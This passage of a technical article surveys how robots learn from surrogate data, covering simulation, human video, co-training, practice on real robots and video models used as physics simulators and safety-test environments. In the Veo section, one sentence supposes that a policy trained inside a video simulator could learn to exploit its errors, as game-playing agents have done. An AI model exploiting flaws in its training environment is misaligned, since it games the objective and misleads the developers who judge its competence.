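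Robotics companies therefore look for surrogate data, meaning training data that stand in for a robot's own physical experience. Sources include simulated demonstrations, videos of people at work, and hand-held grippers that record their own movements as a person uses them like tongs. In May 2026, the startup Shift offered to clean any apartment in New York City for free. Its cleaners wore cameras under the brims of their caps, and the company planned to sell the recordings to robotics companies.

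### Learning to hammer a nail

Understanding AI uses a 2017 experiment to explain why simulated trial and error often isn't enough. In the experiment, reported in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues trained a simulated hand with 24 movable joints to pick up a hammer and drive a nail fully into a board. The nail's position changed between attempts, and friction in the board could resist up to 15 newtons of force, about the weight of a 1.5-kilogram object.

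When the only reward was for a fully driven nail, the policy never learned the task, because random movements never drove the nail in. The researchers then used reward shaping, which rewards steps along the way, such as grasping the hammer. The policy trained this way reached a 90% success rate after 448 rounds of 200 two-second attempts, or about 50 hours of simulated robot time, but it held the hammer awkwardly.

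Next, they added 25 demonstrations by a person who controlled the simulated hand with a sensor glove and a virtual reality headset. A policy that only copied these demonstrations could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. Reinforcement learning then improved the policy, with an extra term that kept pulling it toward the demonstrated actions:

update = Σ_own ∇log π(a | s) · A(s, a) + Σ_demo ∇log π(a | s) · w

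w = 0.1 × 0.95ᵏ × A_max

Here ∇log π(a | s) is the change to the network that makes action a more likely in state s. The advantage A measures how much better an action turned out than the policy's average. The first sum covers the policy's own attempts and the second covers the demonstrations. A_max is the largest advantage in the latest attempts, and k counts the rounds, so the relative weight of the demonstrations falls by 5% per round. By round 55 it was about 6% of its initial value, and the policy succeeded 90% of the time. Training had used 6.1 hours of simulated robot time and needed no shaped reward.

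Understanding AI attributes the awkward grip partly to the simulator's imperfect friction. Rajeswaran and colleagues instead blame the shaped reward, because a person's sense of good technique is hard to express in a formula. Their explanation fits the results better, since the policy trained with demonstrations moved naturally under the same simulated friction. The simulator may still have allowed a grip that would slip in reality. Nobody ran either policy on a physical hand, so it is unknown whether either could drive a real nail. The demonstrations were also surrogate data, because the person who gave them never held a real hammer.

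### The dispute over surrogate data

In his essay *Sporks of AGI*, Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, argues that simulation, human video and hand-held grippers can supplement real robot data but cannot replace it. A reader's comment under the essay summarizes the main reason, which is that a stronger model gets better at distinguishing such surrogate data from real data, so less of what it learns from one carries over to the other. Designers can hide the differences from the model, but then it loses information it needs to generalize. Another reader objected that tennis players can build most of their skill through drills, which are also a surrogate, and that the useful question is how much real match play they need.

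In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine says pilots can learn a great deal in simulators because they know they will have to fly a real airplane and treat the simulator as preparation for it. A model trained on several kinds of data has no such goal and is trained only to do well on each kind. Levine expects models to make better use of simulation once they have learned a lot from real data, much as language models learned from ordinary text before they could benefit from synthetic text.

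Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has built humanoids since the 1990s, makes a more specific objection in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). He argues that human dexterity depends on touch and force, which video does not record, so more video would not help. He points out that even speech recognition, a great success of machine learning, depended on engineers choosing the right input. They cut the sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, using methods from telephone research into what a listener needs to hear.

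Brooks also quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, on the limits of teleoperation, where a person controls a robot remotely to record demonstrations. The operator usually feels no force at the robot's wrists, cannot control its fingers finely and has no sense of touch. Holson estimates the precision at one to three centimeters. That is precise enough to fold a towel, so Brooks can accept that robots fold laundry and still doubt that they will learn to use their hands as people do.

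Other roboticists expect large and varied surrogate data to close most of the gap. Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised a project at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), told Understanding AI that the team had bet that "large amounts of diversity in simulation" would overcome the gap. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics startup Skild, argues that a model trained to adapt to enough simulated environments and robot bodies will also adapt to the real world. According to Brooks, the humanoid makers Figure and Tesla are making a similar bet on videos of people. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed did not share Krishna and Pathak's optimism about simulation. Levine, Brooks and Pathak have commercial interests in the approaches they defend.

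### MolmoBot and 1.7 million simulated demonstrations

Ai2 tested Krishna's bet with a policy trained without real robot data. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes how scripted planners produced 1.7 million demonstrations in simulated homes. A planner chose a grasp, checked that the arm could reach it, carried out the movement and tried again if it failed. Each demonstration had different lighting, surface textures, friction and camera positions. The program also added small errors to the planner's movements, so the data included recoveries from positions that a perfect demonstration would never reach.

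The policy, MolmoBot, learned by copying these demonstrations. Ai2 then tested it in four settings at two institutions, on a real arm that had to pick up objects and put them somewhere else. MolmoBot succeeded in 79.2% of 120 trials. π0.5, a Physical Intelligence model trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data, succeeded in 39.2%.

Ai2's own comparisons suggest that the design of the network contributed more to MolmoBot's 40-point lead over π0.5 than the data did, although Ai2 credits the data. Ai2 used the simulated demonstrations to train a network with the same design as π0, an older Physical Intelligence model. This network did much better than π0, which is good evidence that the data helped. But it succeeded in only 46.5% of trials, which is within the margin of error of π0.5's result. MolmoBot trained on demonstrations from the same collection and scored 33 points higher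 than this network, so most of its lead over π0.5 probably came from other differences, such as its newer vision-language model.

That vision-language model was trained on a large collection of images, text and video before it was trained on simulated robots. Ai2 kept the model's image-processing layers fixed during robot training so that they would not adapt to quirks of the simulated pictures. Simulation therefore replaced the robot demonstrations, but much of the policy's ability to recognize objects came from the earlier training.

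The team also tested how the amount and variety of training data affected policies that only had to pick things up. Going from 10,000 to 50,000 demonstrations improved performance in simulation and reality. Adding more types of objects helped in simulation, but the real-world benefit soon leveled off. Adding more simulated homes had little effect in either setting. These results support diversity less strongly than Krishna's bet would suggest, although each real-world result comes from only 30 trials, and even the smallest set of homes may have been varied enough.

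Doors were much harder. A version of MolmoBot trained only to open doors succeeded in 77.7% of simulated attempts. On a real two-armed mobile robot, it grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two, though hardware faults caused some of the problems. The demonstrations covered only rigid objects and objects with moving parts, such as doors and drawers. Ai2 left out cloth, rope, liquids and tight-fitting parts because current simulators do not model them well enough. MolmoBot's success at moving objects around a table is therefore little evidence of whether it could fold a shirt or hammer a nail.

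### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

Few projects have to choose between simulation and reality, because a policy can learn from both at once, which engineers call co-training. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, studied how much each source contributes. A robot arm had to push a T-shaped block to a target position and angle, using images from two cameras. The policy was a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a movement. In training, it minimized

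L = α L_real + (1 − α) L_sim

where L_real and L_sim are its errors in copying the real and simulated demonstrations, and α sets the weight of the real ones.

Trained on 10 real demonstrations alone, the policy succeeded in 2 of 20 real trials. Adding simulated data in the best mixture raised that to 14. With 50 real demonstrations, the best mixture raised successes from 10 to 19. With 150, the policy succeeded in all 20 trials without simulated data, so adding it could not improve the score. Choosing the best of several mixtures somewhat overstates its benefit, but every mixture the researchers tried with 10 or 50 real demonstrations beat real data alone.

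Simulation could not take over completely. Results dropped sharply when the share of real data fell to zero, and adding more simulated data eventually stopped helping. To measure this with more trials, Wei and colleagues repeated the study with a second, more detailed simulator in place of the real world. They found that the error in the policy's actions roughly followed

error ∝ N_sim^(−0.285) × N_target^(−0.587)

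Here N_sim is the number of demonstrations from the original simulator, and N_target is the number from the environment in which the policy had to work. Doubling N_sim reduces the error by 18%, while doubling N_target reduces it by 33%, so N_sim would have to increase about fourfold to match one doubling of N_target. These exponents apply only to this task and pair of simulators, and Wei and colleagues saw signs that the benefit of simulated data was leveling off faster than the formula predicts.

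Simulated data seemed to help the policy mainly by filling gaps in the real demonstrations. Wei and colleagues compared each movement the real robot made with the most similar examples in the training data. Most of these examples were real, although the policy had trained on ten times as many simulated demonstrations as real ones. The simulated examples were the closest match mainly in situations the real demonstrations had not covered. This would also explain the plateau, since more simulated data cannot help much once the gaps are filled.

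Other studies differ on the best mixture. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) tested several models on physical robots and found that adding more simulated data to an equal mixture of simulated and real data still helped. On the hardest of the four tasks, the score of a model named XR-1 rose from 0.5 to 0.7. The extra data did not make up for the limitations of an older model, ACT, which scored zero on the two hardest tasks with every mixture.

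In *Zero-HLM*, from October 2026, a humanoid did better on one task when trained on 800 simulated demonstrations alone than on 800 simulated and 100 real ones. Policies trained on the 100 real demonstrations plus simulated ones fully succeeded in 9 of 20 trials with 400 simulated demonstrations and in 11 with 800. The paper suggests that differences between the simulated and real images may have limited how well the combined data worked. With 20 trials per task, chance could also account for some of the difference.

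### When a model can tell simulation from reality

Wei and colleagues also tested the central step in Levine's argument. They trained simple classifiers to guess, from a policy's internal activity, whether an image was real or simulated. The classifiers were right every time from activity just after the network had processed the images, and 74 to 93% of the time from activity in the last layer before the action. The policies had therefore learned to tell real images from simulated ones and kept that information until they chose an action.

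Being able to tell the environments apart helped the policies when the physics differed. In the study with two simulators, Wei and colleagues removed all visual differences between the environments but left the physics different. The success rate fell, then recovered when they gave the policy a label identifying the environment. In the original simulator's simplified physics, the block stopped as soon as the arm stopped pushing, so the same image could call for different actions in each environment. When they made the physics identical as well, removing the visual differences improved performance. More accurate physics by itself also raised the success rate by 15.5% compared with the usual simplified version.

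The results support Levine's warning against hiding the differences from a model. They do not support the idea that a model stops benefiting from simulated data once it can recognize them, because these policies did both. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, explain how that is possible. They show that an ideal diffusion policy combines what it learned from each source, and that the weight it gives to the real data is

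ŵ_real = w p_real / [ w p_real + (1 − w) p_sim ]

Here w is the proportion of real data in training, and p_real and p_sim measure how closely the current situation and action match examples from each source in the network's internal representation. If w is 0.5, p_real is 0.3 and p_sim is 0.1, the real data get three-quarters of the weight and the simulated data get the rest.

If the network represents simulated and real scenes completely differently, p_sim is close to zero in the real world and the simulated data contribute nothing. Levine expects this outcome from stronger models. If the network represents them identically, the policy cannot distinguish the two environments and may choose an action that works only in simulation. The best results come when the representations are similar enough for skills to transfer but different enough for the policy to adjust its actions to the environment.

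Lei and colleagues confirmed this in a small artificial problem, where the closeness of the representations explained about half of the variation in error and the proportion of real data explained about a fifth. They then trained robot arms to fit a nut, hang up a mug and put a mug away, using 50 demonstrations from the target environment and about 3,000 simulated ones for each task. Success generally rose as the representations became more similar, as long as the policy could still distinguish the two environments. A training method that encouraged both properties improved success by about 20%.

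### Learning from videos of people

Human video differs from robot data more than a good simulation does, because human hands look and move differently from a robot's. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether π0.5 could still learn from it. People repeated four household tasks while wearing cameras on their heads and, in most experiments, on their wrists. Software reconstructed the 3D paths of their hands, and annotators described each step in words. The recordings totaled 14 hours.

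The robot already had demonstrations of similar tasks, and only the human video showed the new part. For example, robots had packed eggs into cartons, while people sorted them by color. Each task had its own measure of success:

| Task | New part, shown only by people | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | An unfamiliar kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | An unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
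| Clearing a table | Unfamiliar objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting by color | 57% | 78% |

On the egg and dresser tasks, human video helped nearly as much as a similar amount of new data from the robot itself, but it helped clearly less on the table task.

Human video helped only after the model had trained on many kinds of robot data. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models first trained on different fractions of the company's robot tasks and scenes. Human video did not help models trained on none or a quarter of them, and it may have made a model trained on half of them worse on the dresser. Gains appeared at three-quarters and above, and grew when the earlier training included other types of robots. In a plot of the network's internal activity, human and robot data formed separate clusters at first, and the clusters overlapped more as the robot training became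 more varied.

Levine co-wrote the paper, and the result supports the claim in Patel's interview that real data help a model learn from other sources. It fits less well with the claim that stronger models keep surrogate and real data further apart, since broader training brought them together here. A model may still distinguish the two kinds of data when their clusters overlap, as the policies that Wei and colleagues studied could.

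Kareer and colleagues took all the gripper commands from robot data rather than human video, because it is hard to tell from a picture how far a hand has opened around an object. The video supplied the paths of the hands and the order of the steps. This is consistent with Brooks's objection, because every task involved putting objects in the right place and none required the robot to learn from video how hard to squeeze or strike.

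*Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) combined simulation, human video and 80 demonstrations on a real two-armed robot. The policy succeeded in 75% of trials when trained on the simulated and human data first and the robot data last, 55% when all three were mixed from the start, and 45% when trained on human and robot data without simulation. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the ranking is uncertain. The researchers also replaced half the human recordings with recordings of people grasping a bowl in ways the robot never used. They concluded that human video mainly taught the policy what scenes look like, while the real demonstrations determined how it moved.

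Researchers can use human video to prepare a model for robot training. *PhysBrain* (2025) turns first-person video into training material for a vision-language model, and reports that the model then needs less robot data to learn a task. The lack of force data in human video matters less if the video is used only for this preparation, but the robot still has to learn about force from its own contact with objects.

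### Practice on real robots

A demonstration shows what an operator did, but the robot makes its own mistakes, and practice on the real task can correct them. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence trained a model this way, after tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robots. The robot attempts a task, and a person records whether it succeeded and sometimes takes over to correct it. A second network then learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. Its predictions give the advantage of each action:

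A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(after) − V(before)

The reward is −1 per step, and V is the predicted total of the remaining rewards. Suppose a robot folding a shirt has 400 steps left, so V is −400. If 50 steps later it has 300 left, the advantage is −50 − 300 + 400 = 50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If a sleeve slips and the robot has 420 steps left instead, the advantage is −50 − 420 + 400 = −70.

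The policy then trains on all the attempts, good and bad, with a label that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. When the robot is running, the label is always set to positive, which steers the policy toward the better actions in its training data. This lets the system learn from failed attempts without copying them.

Physical Intelligence reports that this practice more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry (tested with button-up shirts), and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90% for T-shirts and shorts, espresso and most stages of assembling cardboard boxes, but lower for button-up shirts. The company also says one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. It ran these tests itself and did not include a version that practiced in simulation, so the results show that real practice works, but not that simulated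 practice would have failed.

Practice took a lot of robot time. The T-shirt policy's output rose 50% over two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections. The box policy used two rounds of 960 attempts each, with a person stepping in to help in 360 of them. Its output fell after the first round, then doubled after the second. At the limit of ten minutes per attempt, the two rounds could take up to 320 hours. In a 2026 conference talk, *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, Levine noted that most robot learning still relies on demonstrations, and presented this kind of practice as a way for robots to keep improving at work. Physical Intelligence has since published a newer general-purpose model, *π0.7* (2026).

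Of the real-robot tasks here, making espresso is the most like hammering, because the robot has to press down the ground coffee and lock a metal handle into the machine. It did this without touch sensors, using three cameras and the positions of its joints and grippers. A joint that stops short of its target can reveal some resistance, which may have been enough for these steps. However, Brooks's claim is about humanlike hands, and this robot had two-jaw grippers. It also learned these steps through real contact with the machine, so its success does not show that video or simulation could have taught them.

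## Video models used as simulators of the physical world

Engineers can train a robot's policy directly on recordings of people, as Physical Intelligence did with π0.5. They can also use recordings to train a video model, a network that generates video. A video model whose output depends on the actions of a robot or a car is a world model, and engineers can test or train a policy inside it. They don't have to write the physics themselves, but the model has to learn it from video, which doesn't show all of it.

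### From noise to the next frame

Most current video models use diffusion, as some robot policies do. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Sora a World Simulator?*, describe the standard version. An encoder compresses a real clip into a list of numbers, x₀, and the training program mixes them with random noise, ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε

The factor ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises, so the clip gradually turns into noise. The network, ε_θ, learns to estimate the noise by minimizing

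L = ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε‖²

To generate a clip, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step. The network also receives one or more real frames, so the clip continues a given scene. For a longer video, the last frames of one clip become the first frames of the next, so any errors in them carry over. Other models, such as GAIA-1, an early world model for driving, generate the video piece by piece, much as a language model adds words.

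A simulator also has to respond to actions. If a robot has recorded its arm's movements, engineers can give the network the arm's future positions along with the current image. Most video has no such record. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains how Genie, a series of models from Google DeepMind, learns without one. One part of Genie learns a short code, or latent action, for the change between successive frames, and another part predicts what follows from the current frame and the code. Each code has a consistent effect, so a user can steer with the codes even though they do not correspond to particular movements of a body. According to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, the third version responds in real time at 24 frames per second, and its worlds stay consistent for minutes.

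Video models are most attractive for scenes that are hard to model in an ordinary physics simulator, which needs a shape, a mass and a friction coefficient for every object and handles cloth and liquids poorly. A video model uses the same calculation for a towel as for a cup, and it can start from a photograph of the actual room.

### Two boxes that look alike

Suppose two closed boxes look exactly alike, but one has a mass of 1 kilogram and the other 10. Both stand on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5. The force needed to move a box is

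F = μmg

which is 0.5 × 1 × 9.8 = 4.9 newtons for the light box and 49 newtons for the heavy one. A robot that pushes each with 20 newtons can tell them apart at once, because only the light one moves. A still image contains nothing that could separate them.

Each clip from a video model that starts from the image can show only one of the possible outcomes. If a tenth of such boxes in its training data were heavy, an ideal model would show the box staying put in about a tenth of its clips. Every clip would look plausible, but about nine in ten would be wrong if the box were actually heavy.

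Two pushes can also separate mass from friction, which the block that might be heavy or rough seemed to make difficult. Once a box slides, its acceleration is

a = F/m − μg

Pushes of 10 and 20 newtons accelerate the light box at 5.1 and 15.1 meters per second squared. The extra 10 newtons increases the acceleration by 10 meters per second squared, so the mass is 1 kilogram, whatever the friction. This calculation requires knowing the force, which a robot can measure but a camera does not record.

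A video of someone pushing a box can show how slippery the floor is, because the box slows down at a rate of μg after the person lets go. The slide doesn't show the box's mass, since the light box and the heavy one would both travel about 10 centimeters from a speed of 1 meter per second. A collision can show the ratio of their masses. If the light box runs into the heavy one and they stick together, they move off at an eleventh of the original speed, which means the heavy box has ten times the mass. The person's effort is another clue, and a model could learn from thousands of videos which kinds of boxes are usually heavy. But none of this would identify the heavier of two identical-looking boxes that nobody has touched.

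*World Models and the Data Problem in Robotics* (Jang, 2026) makes the same point as Brooks, that video does not record force or touch. Jang, a researcher at NVIDIA, expects that a model trained on enough video will need only a little force and touch data, but says this has yet to be demonstrated.

### Watching and acting

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) sets out both sides of an older question, whether a system can understand the world by watching it. One side argues that a model needs some grasp of how things move, fall and mix to predict the next frame well, just as language models learned grammar by predicting text. The other side argues that a model that only watches cannot intervene, so it has trouble distinguishing causation from correlation. For example, people mostly push boxes that they expect to be able to move,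 so a model trained on videos of them might conclude that pushed boxes nearly always move.

In the classic experiment on this question, from 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein took ten pairs of kittens that had grown up mostly in darkness and put each pair in a striped drum for three hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness while the other rode in a small gondola that copied the first one's movements, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to stretch out their paws toward an approaching surface and to avoid the deep side of a visual cliff, a sheet of glass over an apparent drop, but the riding kittens did neither. Held and Hein concluded that an animal has to see the results of its own movements to learn to guide them by sight.

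Critics offered other explanations. The passengers may have seen depth but learned to ignore it, because what they saw had nothing to do with their own steps. They may also have been bored. The psychologist Richard Walk and colleagues later found that kittens that could not walk around still learned to avoid the deep side if they had something interesting to watch, such as moving toy cars. However, Hein, Held and a colleague reported in 1970 that kittens that had moved actively with one eye open and passively with the other could guide their movements only with the first eye, which general boredom would not explain.

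The passively carried kittens in Held and Hein's experiment behaved normally after two days of free movement in the light. Together with Walk's result, this suggests that they had learned a good deal by watching but had not learned to connect sight with their own movements. Kittens are weak evidence about neural networks, but a robot could also learn this way, by watching a great deal and then acting a little.

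### Inside and outside the training range

Researchers can test what a video model has learned by showing it situations that were missing from its training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained models of several sizes on up to 3 million clips of simple simulated balls. All the balls had the same density, so a ball's size determined its mass. The models received three frames, enough to work out the balls' speed, and had to continue the clip.

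For a ball moving at constant speed, the model's average speed error was 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the training range. Measuring the true clips the same way gave an error of 0.010, so the model was almost perfect. Outside the range, the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large, and neither more data nor a larger network reliably reduced it.

The models seemed to copy the most similar training example. After training on fast balls that moved left or right, a model could make a slow ball reverse direction mid-clip. If every red object in training had been a ball, a red square turned into a ball.

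Video models did better with new combinations of familiar things. Kang and colleagues built each scene from four of eight kinds of objects, which gives 70 combinations, and kept ten of them out of training. When they increased the training set from 6 combinations to 60, and from 600,000 clips to 6 million, the share of physically implausible videos fell from 67% to 10%. This kind of generalization may matter more for a household robot, which mostly encounters familiar objects in new arrangements.

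Those networks learned to predict motion from scratch in a toy world, but *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested six large video models that had already learned from other video. The researchers trained the models further on 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling that shook as in an earthquake. They also gave the models the ceiling's motion, but no equation for the lamp's motion. Before this training, none of the models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. Afterward, the best model, Wan, had a typical horizontal error of 19 millimeters in new cases, which is less than one pixel. When the researchers halved, replaced or stopped the shaking partway through, Wan predicted the lamp's response accurately in 60 of 63 tests.

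A stricter test used the fact that a real pendulum takes slightly longer to swing when it swings farther:

T ≈ T₀ (1 + θ²/16)

Here T₀ is the period of a very small swing and θ is the largest angle, in radians. The period grows by about 7% as θ increases from 10 to 60 degrees. The effects that cause this growth made up only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training clips, so a model could have left them out with little penalty. Five of the six models still reproduced the longer period after receiving two seconds of a true swing.

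Given a single image of the lamp at 60 degrees, only Wan reproduced the lamp's motion, in three of four repetitions. In the video from another model, Hunyuan, the lamp stayed motionless at an angle. Hunyuan could continue a swing correctly, so it had learned how the lamp moves but could not infer from one image that the lamp was about to fall. This failure is less serious for a simulator because a robot usually has several seconds of recent video.

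Li and colleagues show that Kang and colleagues' results are not a general limit on learning physics from video. But the lamp was an easy case in one respect, because a pendulum's period depends mainly on its length, which is visible, and a heavier lamp of the same shape would swing at the same rate. The models were also trained on thousands of clips of that one system, whereas a general simulator has to handle whatever is in the picture.

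### Realistic pictures and correct physics

Motamed and colleagues created the Physics-IQ test to measure how well general video models predict real events. They filmed 66 small experiments, such as toppling a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, from three angles. A model receives either a single frame or up to the first three seconds of a video, usually with a description of the scene, and generates the next five seconds. The score measures how closely the result matches the real video in where, when and how much things move, and in its pixels. Two recordings of the same experiment never match exactly, so the researchers filmed everything twice and set the score for the agreement between the two recordings at 100.

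The best of the eight models, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, although its videos looked the most realistic. A vision-language model asked to pick out the generated video from a pair was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Across all eight models, realism and physical correctness were not significantly correlated. Sora lost some points because it often cut to a new camera angle, which the test penalizes. Other mistakes were physical. When someone lowered a burning match into a glass of water, Runway Gen 3 produced a candle out of nowhere, and the match lit it.

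Scores have since risen a good deal. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports results for NVIDIA's largest model of that name, including a version that generates several videos and uses a second model to pick the best. Meanwhile, *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found that about a third of the test's descriptions were unclear or wrong, and that unrelated movements in some videos affected the score. On the corrected version, the best of six models that started from one image scored about 35, and the ranking changed considerably. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (October 2026) reported higher scores on the corrected test.

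| Model | Version of the test | From one image | From video |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet (2025) | Original | 20.3 | 29.5 |
| Cosmos 3 | Original | 43.8 | 59.7 |
| Cosmos 3, best of several videos | Original | 48.9 | 63.4 |
| Best in *World Models Need a Physical Registry* | Corrected | 43.6 | 45.1 |

Three seconds of video helped Cosmos 3 by about 15 points, perhaps partly because speed, like mass, is invisible in a still image.

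Physics-IQ compares each video with one real outcome, so it does not show which physical law a model broke. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested videos against individual laws. In one of their 40 tasks, for example, two pendulums of equal length but different mass should have the same period. Such measurements make up 85% of the score, and the other 15% depends on whether the objects stay consistent and the required events are visible. A video that scores below 80 out of 100 for consistency gets zero for physics. As a check, they also scored animations computed from the correct equations, which averaged 97.5 for physics.

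Eight current models generated 1,280 videos. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 had the highest average score, 57.8 out of 100, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.9 and Cosmos 3 with 42.5. All eight scored at least 93 on the task with connected vessels, where water settles at the same level in each vessel. On the task with ice containing a stone, all eight scored zero for physics.

The models did worse on free fall than one might expect, with an average score of only 26.6. At least 12 of those points came from the consistency check, which every video passed. The videos were supposed to show the distance fallen growing with the square of the time. Mass has no effect on that if air resistance is negligible, and the pattern is visible in any video of a falling ball, so missing information cannot explain the failure. These models would be poor simulators for training a robot to catch a ball.

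The automatic scores ranked pairs of videos in the same order as a human judge 52% of the time, while two human judges agreed with each other 57% of the time. Small differences between models may therefore mean little, but the difference between 27 for free fall and 93 or more for connected vessels is too large to dismiss.

### Robot policies in generated video

Rankings of robot policies in ordinary simulators showed that a simulator with poor physics in general can still be useful for a narrow job. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with Veo 2, a video model from Google DeepMind. They trained it further on a large collection of robot recordings to predict video from the current image and a series of future robot poses. It generated the views from all four of the robot's cameras together. The policy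 took these images as input and produced the next movements, Veo generated the resulting video, and the cycle repeated for eight seconds. People then judged whether the robot had succeeded.

The tests covered eight policies for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag. Veo ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials, which gives the comparison a firmer basis than most.

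The researchers also used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects to photographs of the robot's table, then built matching scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, Veo correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would affect success least, a new background more, and a new object to pick up most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but four kinds of change are too few to measure a correlation with any precision. The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it often reached for a more familiar banana.

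Generated video is particularly useful for tests that would be dangerous in a laboratory. In one edited scene, a person's hand was near a red block, and the simulated robot touched the hand when told to grab the block quickly. In another, the robot closed a laptop while a pair of scissors was still lying on it. When the researchers rebuilt the scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

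Veo was still weakest at simulating contact. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else, especially when small objects were involved. The policies were trained on real demonstrations and only evaluated in Veo, so they could not have learned to exploit these errors. A policy trained inside Veo might learn to exploit them, as the game-playing agents did with errors in their simulators.

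### Planning after 62 hours of robot video

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that Meta first trained on more than a million hours of internet video without action labels. Meta then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a version that predicts the effect of an arm's movements. Without further training, this version controlled robot arms in two laboratories and could pick up objects and put them somewhere else.

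V-JEPA 2 does not generate pictures. It predicts a list of numbers that summarizes the next image, which allows it to leave out details such as the texture of the tabletop. The robot receives a photograph of the desired result, and the planner looks for the actions that minimize

‖ẑ(a₁, …, a_H) − z_goal‖

Here z_goal is the summary of the photograph, and ẑ is the predicted summary after the actions a₁ to a_H. The robot replans after each action, as the Dream-MPC agent did. The robot data were needed mainly to connect movements with their visible effects, much as with the kittens. The tasks did not require the robot to judge how heavy an object was before touching it.

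Jang prefers models that generate pictures, because people can check whether the model understands a task. Physics-IQ scores are a reason for caution, since realistic video can contain impossible events. But the pictures may expose some errors that would be hard to find in a list of numbers.

Jang's example is DreamZero, a model with 14 billion parameters that predicts future video and the robot's actions together. Adding 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or a different robot, without action data, improved its results by more than 42% in relative terms. It adapted to a new robot after 30 minutes of data from that robot. DreamZero also attempts tasks missing from its robot data, such as untying shoelaces. Jang says it usually makes the right kind of movement but is neither accurate nor reliable.

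Human video can also show a method that the robot cannot use. To pick up a credit card from a table, a person slides a fingertip under its edge. A robot with a two-jaw gripper has to push the card to the edge of the table and grip it from the side. Jang notes that the robot would have to learn this from data for its own kind of body.

### Generated roads for driverless cars

Video models are better suited to simulating driving than to simulating the handling of objects, because a car is supposed to avoid contact. Passing a parked truck safely depends on where the truck is and whether it will move, and hardly at all on the truck's mass. In February 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator based on Genie 3 (Waymo, 2026). By then, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, and billions more in simulation.

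Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of ordinary video, so the simulator that Waymo built from it can show events that Waymo's cars have never recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant on the road and a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in the water. Waymo trained the model further to also produce lidar data, the distance measurements that its cars make with lasers.

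Engineers using the Waymo World Model can change the weather or time of day with a written description, rearrange the road and other traffic, or specify how the car drives. Specifying how the car drives lets them replay a real event and check whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. Older methods that rebuild a scene from recordings break down visually when the car leaves the recorded route, because the cameras didn't record what was there. The Waymo World Model fills in the missing parts, so the result looks right but is partly invented. It can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with all of the car's sensors, which Waymo considers the most faithful use because it starts from real footage.

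Waymo says the simulator provides a more rigorous safety test, and Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the company also wants to train its cars on rare situations. Waymo's announcement includes no measurements of how closely simulated drives match real ones. Engineers could compare the two for ordinary traffic, where the company has plenty of recordings, but this is much harder for the rare events that make the simulator most attractive, because there is little real data on them.

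Shallow and deep floodwater can look alike from above, so a video model trained only on footage of floods has to assume a depth when it simulates a car driving down a flooded street. If most cars in its training videos got through, the simulated car may get through too, whatever the real depth.

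## AI-designed machines that passed in simulation and were then built

The arms, cars and drones in the earlier cases had fixed bodies that a program learned to control. When an algorithm also designs the body, a simulator's errors can favor strange shapes as well as strange movements. *BRIDGE* (2026), which describes designing a humanoid's body and control together, notes that most earlier work of this kind was done only in simulation and often ignored whether the robot could be manufactured.

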